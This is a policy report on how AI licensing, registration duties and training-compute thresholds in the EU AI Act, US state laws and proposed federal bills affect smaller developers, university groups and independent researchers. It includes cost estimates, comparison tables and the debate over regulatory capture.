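# How licensing and compute thresholds affect smaller AI developers and researchers

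## What licences and compute thresholds are, and who counts as a smaller developer

AI licensing means requiring official permission before someone trains a large AI model, obtains the chips to train one, or uses a finished one. A government that wants such a rule, or a milder one, has to specify which models it covers. Several have used a compute threshold, which is the total amount of calculation used to train a model above which legal duties begin. The European Union's AI Act contains one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also discusses a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, and a California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

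People disagree about how such rules affect startups, university groups, independent researchers and anyone who adapts someone else's model. Some expect licensing to protect the largest companies from competition. Others say a high enough threshold won't affect anyone small, and a third group accepts that small labs will lose something but thinks the safety is worth it. The dispute is about the rules' distributional effect, meaning how their burdens and benefits are divided among different people, rather than their total effect.

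In November 2026 the US government announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to four South-East Asian countries would need its permission, and that curbs on renting such chips remotely to Chinese firms would follow. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, data centres that had counted on Chinese customers began offering their spare capacity to American ones. The hourly rent of Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 to $7.19. Ronit Jain, whose startup Liquid Compute tracks that price, attributed the fall to the extra supply, although the rent had already been slipping in October. If he is right, the restrictions on Chinese firms made computing slightly cheaper for other renters.

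### Licences and weaker duties

A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. Registration asks less: a developer gives an authority its name and some particulars, and may then go ahead. A duty of notification attaches to an event, such as a training run about to start or a model that has just crossed a threshold. Reporting means handing over information about the work itself, often at intervals, such as test results, security measures or accidents. The practical difference shows when the office never answers. An applicant for a licence may not start, while a developer who has registered, notified or reported can usually carry on. (The labels can mislead. If officials can refuse a registration or strike a name off the register, registration works as a licence.)

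According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the American order required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government of planned and ongoing training. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The European Act requires companies training models with more than 10^25 operations to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Some of these requirements are demanding, but neither rule made developers wait for approval before training.

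The stage at which a government requires permission matters as much as how strict the requirement is. A rule about training applies only to people who train models above the compute threshold. Because developers can estimate a training run's compute beforehand, officials can act before the model exists.

Compute-access licensing requires permission or an identity check to buy, rent or pool AI chips. It can affect people who have no plan to train anything large. Heim and Koessler point out that the American order also required anyone who possessed a computing cluster above a certain speed to report it, whether they trained models on it or only ran them.

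Rules about using a finished model affect the most people, because most people who depend on AI never train a model. The Los Angeles Times reported in *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI's pricing power looks fragile* (2026) that the US government lifted restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model around the end of June 2026, days after regulators had asked OpenAI to stagger a release. Such a request involves no formal licence, but customers outside the first group still have to wait.

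### Counting the operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* compares compute to the distance a car travels. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week.

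For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds another four.

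For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under two thirds of the European threshold. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N counts only the parameters that a token passes through.

Regulators have to decide which computing to count in the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. They leave out earlier test runs and later refinement. The preamble to the EU's Act also counts fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would leave refinement out, partly because it usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training,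 and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Those figures date from 2024. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a finished base model by rewarding good answers, so the total now depends more on which definition regulators choose.

Regulators' concern is danger, but thresholds count operations mainly because anyone can calculate the total early and cheaply, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for risk and want it used only as an initial filter, with closer tests determining what a developer must do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary.

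The two meanings of "frontier model" illustrate this imperfection. In the laws, the term generally means a general-purpose model above a stated amount of compute. In ordinary use, it means one of the most capable models of its time. Bommasani and colleagues use the ordinary sense, and their examples from March 2025 include QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 32 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb, a model of that size would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the data in the worked case. QwQ-32B was therefore very probably a frontier model in the ordinary sense but not in the legal one.

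### From operations to dollars

A threshold in FLOP can be converted into money because chips are rented by the hour. The cost is the number of operations divided by the speed a chip sustains, converted from seconds to hours and multiplied by the hourly rent. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training, has a rated speed of just under 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of the rated speed, is a reasonable estimate of their sustained speed. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 6.9 million chip-hours, which costs about $14 million at $2 an hour.

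Two dollars an hour is now too low for an H100 rental. H100 contract prices rose from $1.45–$2.00 an hour in December 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 by April 2026, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals at specialist cloud companies and a provisional median of $3.53 for advertised on-demand rates. Nebius, one of these companies, raised its list price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

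| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Rent at $2.00 | Rent at $2.74 | Rent at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | $140,000 | $190,000 | $245,000 |
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP (the worked case) | 4.4 million | $9 million | $12 million | $15 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $140 million | $190 million | $245 million |

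Newer chips change these sums only slightly. Nebius charges $8.50 an hour for Nvidia's B200, which is 1.9 times what it charges for an H100, and the B200's rated speed is a little over twice as high.

The size of the order probably matters more. In December 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents computing capacity, wrote that prices were rising for large, well-networked blocks of chips and falling for blocks below about 5,000, as IBTimes UK reported in *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Musk is one buyer and gave no percentages. A block of 5,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about two months but would need about 19 months for 10^26, so anyone aiming for 10^26 needs the kind of large block that Musk says is getting more expensive.

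These figures cover the rent for one successful training run. A developer also pays for earlier experiments, failed runs, data, staff and later refinement. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that developing a cutting-edge model costs several billion dollars, which only five companies have been able to spend. That is at least ten times the rent for 10^26 FLOP at the October transaction price. The table therefore gives a minimum cost and is most useful for ruling people out, since anyone who can't pay the rent will not cross the threshold by training alone.

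### Who the smaller developers are

In this report, smaller developers are startups, university groups, nonprofits and individuals that train or adapt models with far less money and compute than the leading companies. They otherwise have very little in common.

Some startups are small only by comparison. Second Thoughts counts hundreds of AI startups that have raised $100 million or more. A company with $100 million could hire lawyers, and it could rent the chips for a 10^25 run and have most of its money left. The European threshold could therefore apply to it, but it couldn't afford a 10^26 run. A startup on its first funding may have far less. Liquid Compute raised $15 million in September 2026, and a model developer with that sum couldn't afford to rent the chips for one 10^25 run. A training threshold at that level won't affect it directly, but a rule on access to finished models might,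 if its product runs on a large company's model.

Prices have recently pushed young companies in that direction. Over 2026, renting AI chips became more expensive while using finished models became cheaper, as Phillips (2026) showed in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*.

A university group typically relies on fixed-term grants, and much of its work depends on students who will leave. Its members may come from many countries, which matters a good deal if a rule depends on nationality. It has the advantage of belonging to an institution that can sign forms and take responsibility for security. The university may also own a shared cluster, so a rule about possessing hardware could cover it even if none of its groups trains anything large.

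An independent researcher has no such institution. Much independent work consists of testing and probing existing models. The training threshold barely affects researchers who do this work, but they depend almost entirely on access to the models.

Downstream modifiers, who further train or alter a model that another party built, can belong to any of these groups. They often start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Fine-tuning all of a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $800 of H100 time at the October transaction price. Nobody working at that scale comes near a threshold if a rule counts only the modifier's own computing. But if the rule adds the original training to the modifier's total, a person who spent $800 could be responsible for a model that cost tens of millions of dollars.

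SB 1047 treated a covered model as a new covered model if it was fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and as a derivative of the original if it was fine-tuned with less. Renting that much compute at October's price would have cost about $57 million, far more than most people who adapt models can afford.

### How a permit keeps people out

The most visible barrier is the cost of applying, which includes the application fee and the audits, lawyers and security work that an application requires. Many of these are fixed compliance costs, which are about the same whatever the applicant's size, so they take up a larger share of a small budget.

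A licensing delay can cost a developer more than the licence fee. Suppose the developer in the worked case has reserved 2,000 H100s for its three-month run, at a rent of $12 million, and the licensing office takes another three months to decide. Keeping the chips idle for that time would cost about another $12 million. Giving them up is risky when chips are scarce. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and *The Great GPU Shortage*, also from SemiAnalysis, put the rise in H100 rents at 40%. A large company with its own data centre can use its chips for other work while it waits. For a doctoral student with a year of funding left, a three-month delay may prevent the project from happening.

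Eligibility conditions can exclude developers whether or not they can afford the fees. A rule may admit only residents of certain countries, incorporated companies, approved partners or those with a secure facility. The restrictions on foreign access to Fable 5 were of this type. An independent researcher can be excluded for not being incorporated, even if nobody has assessed whether the work is dangerous.

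The risk of refusal also does harm before the office makes any decision. SemiAnalysis' prices for contracts of three months or longer assume that the customer pays a quarter in advance. For the run above, that would be about $3 million, which the developer might lose if the office refused the licence. A large company can absorb that loss and turn to another project. A startup with one project may not find an investor willing to take the risk, and so may never apply. The office's records don't include people who give up at that stage, so the refusal rate can be low even if licensing excludes many developers.

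## Which developers today's laws and bills cover

Developers can train large models in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois without an official's approval, but the laws there require them to publish information about their models and report accidents. The three states also require the largest companies to publish a plan for managing severe risks. New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027. In Congress, a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act would sort developers into three tiers, and the AI company Anthropic has been circulating a draft of its own.

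| Rule | Training compute | Size test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10^23 FLOP (an indicator) | None | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP | None | Also notify the Commission, evaluate and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | As above |
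| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million yearly revenue | Publish a report on each new model and report incidents; large developers also follow a public safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | As in California | As in California; large developers also file ownership details and pay a fee | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 FLOP | As in California | As in California; large developers also need an outside audit | Starts January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
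| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Three tiers, by revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Reports from all; framework, audit and registration for large developers; a licensed verifier for very large ones | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill | "Very large" models | In its June framework, over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research a year | Testing, safety plans, public reports, incident reports, outside evaluation | Private draft |

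*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares the state bills and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

### The European Union's two lines

Quite small organisations can reach the lower European threshold. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate text, speech, images or video. At the October 2026 transaction price, renting the chips for that much compute costs about $190,000, which a university group with a good grant could afford. The duties at this level are mostly paperwork. They apply only to developers who put a model on the European market, and the Act reduces them for some open-source releases.

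The EU's Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and could pose a systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model and report incidents, as described earlier. Neither of the Act's compute thresholds has a revenue test, so it is the only one of the four laws under which a startup with no sales can face the full set of duties.

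In *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) advised the Commission to use compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The current threshold of 10^25 FLOP does this imprecisely, since many well-funded startups could pay for a training run of that size. Erben and colleagues also propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit compute for pre-training, so a startup would have to deal with the Commission before it had a model.

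The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is therefore €15 million. That is three times the yearly turnover of a startup with €5 million in sales.

### California, New York and Illinois

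SB 53, which according to Alston & Bird (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. These companies are "frontier developers", and those that also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers". Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only the large ones must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

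New York's original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended Act replaces the cost test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* reports that it also cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Governor Hochul signed this version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* (2026).

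The change from compute to revenue greatly helps well-funded startups with few sales. A startup that spent $400 million on a training run but had hardly any customers would have been a large developer under the old definition, with the full set of duties. Under the new one, it would have only the lighter duties until its sales grew. Established companies with large sales don't get this relief, because gross revenue need not come from AI. A bank with $10 billion in revenue would count as a large frontier developer from its first training run above 10^26 FLOP, however small its AI team.

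New York also has the state requirement that looks most like a permit. Before a large frontier developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement identifies the company, its contacts and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners. The company also pays a share of the department's costs. This is registration, because the company submits details about itself rather than a training plan for officials to judge. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue don't have to file.

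Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes most of its duties from the other two states' laws, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Its main addition is an audit by an outside party. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the disclosure and whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027 and that the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

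Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers regard the three laws together as a national standard in practice, because developers of the most advanced models will offer those models in all three states. That seems right for the companies the laws cover, but a developer that stays below 10^26 FLOP has no obligations under any of the three.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill has the same compute threshold as the state laws but divides developers differently. It uses two totals from the preceding 36 months, gross revenue and spending on AI development, and includes the company's affiliates in both.

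Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, regardless of revenue. When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report giving a contact, the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments made under its safety framework. Developers in this tier don't need a framework, so many may have no results to include. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If someone's life is in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another law enforcement agency. Penalties for violations can reach $1 million a day. The report looks cheap to produce, but the deadlines may be harder to meet for a company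 with no compliance staff.

A large frontier developer is one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the Under Secretary, it must also summarise the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee, and the penalty for doing so is $10,000 a day. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a properly completed statement, so this too is a registration requirement.

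Very large frontier developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development, need an "independent verification organization" as well as the auditor. The auditor checks whether the company kept to its own framework, while the verification organization judges whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verification organization reports at least every six months and can see unredacted records.

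To move up a tier under the federal bill, a company has to meet both the AI spending threshold and the revenue threshold. A company that has spent $5 billion on AI and taken in $40 million stays in the bottom tier. So does the bank with $10 billion in revenue if it has spent only $400 million on AI, although it is a large developer under California's law. The bill can also be stricter than state laws. Its $50 million revenue threshold covers three years, an average of less than $17 million a year. A lab with $30 million in yearly sales and $1.5 billion in AI spending would therefore count as large under the bill but not under California's law.

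The bill places no duties on companies that only use other firms' AI tools, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, wrote that they would have the lightest requirements. The bill's lightest duties fall on developers above the compute threshold.

It is less clear whether the bill covers people who fine-tune other companies' models. Its definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Under a literal reading, someone who spends $800 fine-tuning an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train has produced a frontier model and may have become a frontier developer. But the bill defines a frontier developer as one who trained the model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, which could well mean only the developer's own computing. Although the wording doesn't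 settle the question, the sponsors probably intended this narrower reading, because the broader one would require hobbyists to report safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. The EU has a separate rule for modified models.

### Licensed auditors and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act does require a licence, but for verification organisations, not AI developers. An applicant must submit its methods and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan, and must revoke it if, for instance, the methods become obsolete.

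Some smaller organisations in this field earn their income by testing models, and this licence could affect them more than any compute threshold. A group that depends on contracts from AI companies might have trouble showing that it is independent of them. It could still work as a subcontractor to a licensed organisation, but its part of the work would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest, qualifications and confidentiality. The sponsors seem to have expected few verifiers at first. The duty to hire one would not begin until a year after the Under Secretary has licensed a verifier with capacity to take the work, and a federal watchdog would report every year on barriers to entering the market.

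The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model in an emergency, whatever the developer's size. The Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. The developer can ask for a hearing within the department. Courts cannot review the order until it becomes final, except on constitutional grounds.

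Few developers are likely to receive such an order. It would do more harm to a young company with only one product, which 45 days without sales could put out of business, than to a competitor with several models, which would survive. An order also covers modified versions of the named model, including fine-tuned and compressed ones, and later models trained largely on its outputs. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. A startup that sells an adapted version in partnership with the developer could therefore have to stop selling it. Someone who downloaded the weights and has no dealings with the developer probably would not have to stop, unless the Secretary issued a separate order.

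The bill may change before Congress votes on it. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the same areas, and Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Trahan outlined a revision on 19 November that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but she had not released its text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted on 1 December that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which will have Democratic majorities.

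### Anthropic's draft and two other bills

Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework covers a company only if its models are very large and it has either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives these figures in its account of the draft bill, but they are the framework's thresholds, and the bill's may differ. In commentary that the newsletter thezvi collected, the politician Alex Bores said the draft closely matches the framework but is weaker.

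Anthropic's framework would cover some well-funded startups that the FRONTIER Act would place in its lowest tier. The bill keeps a company without revenue in that tier however much it spends, whereas high spending alone is enough for the framework to apply. Companies below both the framework's revenue and spending thresholds would have no obligations under it, even if they trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

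Covered developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would review the developers regularly but would only have to register with the Department of Commerce. Charlie Bullock, a commentator in thezvi, objects that without licences the evaluators will compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audit. That seems a fair worry, since the labs choose and pay them. But a small evaluator could register more easily than it could get a licence. To halt a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of catastrophe, so the draft protects developers of every size from sudden suspension better than the FRONTIER Act does.

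Another bill, the American AI Security Act, comes closer to a licence. Introduced on 10 November 2026, it would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. Unlike under an ordinary licence, the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The bill would not require approval for training. It departs from the executive order of June 2026, which disclaims mandatory licensing.

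The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is at the other extreme in its coverage. It would give the Department of Homeland Security power to order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, but only if the operator had earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. Few startups would come near the second figure. (The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a prohibition and has no tiers of this sort.)

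### Four imagined developers

Four example developers illustrate the effect of these thresholds. The first is a university group that trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens, which takes just over 10^23 FLOP. The second is a startup with $5 million in yearly sales whose model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $38 million in rented compute. The third is a well-funded startup that trained a model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP for about $380 million. Over three years it has spent $2 billion on AI, including $1.2 billion in the past year, and has had $10 million in revenue. The fourth is a leading company with a model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, yearly revenue of $15 billion and even higher spending.

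| Developer | EU AI Act | State laws, once in force | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June size test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group, 10^23 | General-purpose duties, if it releases the model in Europe | None | None | Outside |
| Startup, 2 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | None | None | Outside |
| Heavily funded startup, 2 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk duties | Lighter duties | Lowest tier | Inside, through spending |
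| Leading company, 5 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk duties | Full duties | Very large | Inside |

The university group would need a thousand times as much computing to reach the American threshold, which would cost $190 million to rent. The European paperwork is the only requirement in any of these laws that applies to the group, and it can avoid that by keeping the model for its own research instead of sharing it.

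The second startup's obligations differ most between the United States and Europe. In the United States it has no obligations under any rule in the table, because its model used a fifth of the threshold training compute. In Europe it must meet the same kinds of evaluation, incident reporting and security requirements as the leading company, which has 3,000 times its revenue. Its founder might reasonably release the model in the United States first, or stop training a little short of 10^25 FLOP.

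Whether the heavily funded startup falls into the heavier tier depends on which test legislators choose. Its low revenue keeps it out of that tier in every state and in the FRONTIER Act, though it has spent twice the federal bill's $1 billion minimum. If it signed one customer for $45 million, its revenue over the 36 months would pass $50 million, and it would become a large frontier developer on the first day of the next month. Once the bill had been law for a year, the company would then have 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. Under Anthropic's test, the sale would not change the company's tier, because its spending already puts it in the heavier one.

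The leading company meets every test, and under the FRONTIER Act it would pay for an annual audit and a verifier's reports every six months. The American rules require transparency reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the company's next model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the company could release it in California without such a report, but would still have the full systemic-risk duties for it in Europe.

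## The view that licensing protects large companies from competition

Some of the companies that these laws cover wanted them to pass. Anthropic publicly supported California's SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that restrain it or of the officials who enforce them. They reason that a company seldom asks for a rule that hurts it unless the rule hurts its competitors more.

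### The critics' case

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, against requiring a licence to build a state-of-the-art model. They thought the requirement would be unenforceable, because people with bad intentions would train models without a licence, and governments would have to monitor data centres ever more closely as training got cheaper. They noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that training Falcon, then one of the best open language models, on 384 A100 chips for two months cost under $1 million. (At 40% of the chips' rated speed, that is about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of the European threshold for systemic risk.) They thought a licence for only the most powerful models might be more feasible,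 but expected it to delay the problem by a few years at most.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expected licensing to leave a handful of companies in control of advanced models. If thousands of apps run on one model, a security flaw in it affects all of them, and a job applicant whom the model rates poorly could be rejected by every employer that uses it. A few providers would decide what people may say to a chatbot and what it says back. The licensed companies would also gain influence over policy, since they could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. Kapoor and Narayanan preferred to have academics, companies and nonprofits all building and testing advanced models.

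If training becomes so cheap that nobody can enforce licensing, it can't protect large companies from competition for long. But a startup with investors and paying customers will still apply for a licence or give up, while an anonymous group renting chips abroad may go ahead without one. Licensing could therefore fail to stop dangerous developers and still keep out law-abiding small ones.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups. By August 2026 he was warning of a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. In remarks that appear in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026),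 he said that models would wait in line for a government test before release and that China would win.

In October 2026 Sacks wrote that Anthropic's draft bill treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models and "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later added that a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model of that size presumably "inherits the full weight of the regime", according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece that takes his side.

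The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, makes the case on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech". In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that startups would have to divert money and people from their products to deal with complicated rules, and that consumers would have fewer choices. They also object that training costs are hard to attribute to one developer and that compute thresholds quickly become outdated, so they prefer thresholds based on revenue. The firm has a financial interest in the outcome because it manages funds that own shares in startups. According to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, says Biden administration officials told him "don't fund AI startups" because AI would belong to two or three big companies working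 closely with the government. If his recollection is right, some officials wanted to exclude startups from the outset, but this is one man's account, and he says part of it is a paraphrase.

The latest round of debate began on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) summarises his proposals for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, even those used only internally, submit to independent audits, and give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block models, and above certain levels of capability it could stop training or release if safeguards were missing, without first identifying an imminent danger. Amodei also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60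 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules written for labs with large legal teams let those labs shape the rules and then shut everyone else out.

### How a rule can pay the company that obeys it

Critics argue that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If obeying a rule costs $2 million a year whatever the developer's size, a developer with a yearly budget of $10 million pays 20% of it, while one with $1 billion pays 0.2%. Part of the cost usually grows with the company, because a bigger company has more models to test. If that part comes to 1% of the budget, the shares are 21% and 1.2%. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) contrasts compliance costs with liability for damage, which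 grows with what a product does and so would fall mainly on the companies with the most users.

Studies of other regulated industries can help estimate how large F is in practice. The arithmetic shows only which companies a given cost hurts more. It doesn't yet explain why a large company would want to pay $2 million it could have kept.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation out and shape it for their own benefit, because a government can do things they can't, such as keep out new competitors. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise and lobby, while each customer loses too little to bother. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, is a standard example. As Townhall points out, it never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years.

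Stigler thought small firms had more influence in a regulated industry than in an unregulated one, because politicians consider a firm's political strength as well as its sales. People who cite him against AI licensing tend to leave this out. When the US government rationed oil imports, it gave the smallest refiners the largest quotas relative to their size, and the startup exemptions in AI bills look rather like those quotas. His theory predicts that existing firms will gain at the expense of newcomers and customers, but not that the biggest existing firms will always beat the smaller ones.

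Steven Salop and David Scheffman gave a more exact condition in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A dominant company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the price it can charge rises by more than its cost per unit. For example, if a rule costs each company $2 million a year, a company with 10 million subscribers pays 20 cents per subscriber, while a rival with 100,000 pays $20 per subscriber and may well close. If the rival's departure lets the large company charge each subscriber $1 more a year, it earns an extra $10 million, or $8 million after paying for the rule. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the large company to lose money first.

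The example works only if the rival leaves the market or never enters it, because a fixed cost gives a company that stays in business little reason to change its prices. It also assumes that no third company would take the customers, which is doubtful in a market where several rich companies compete.

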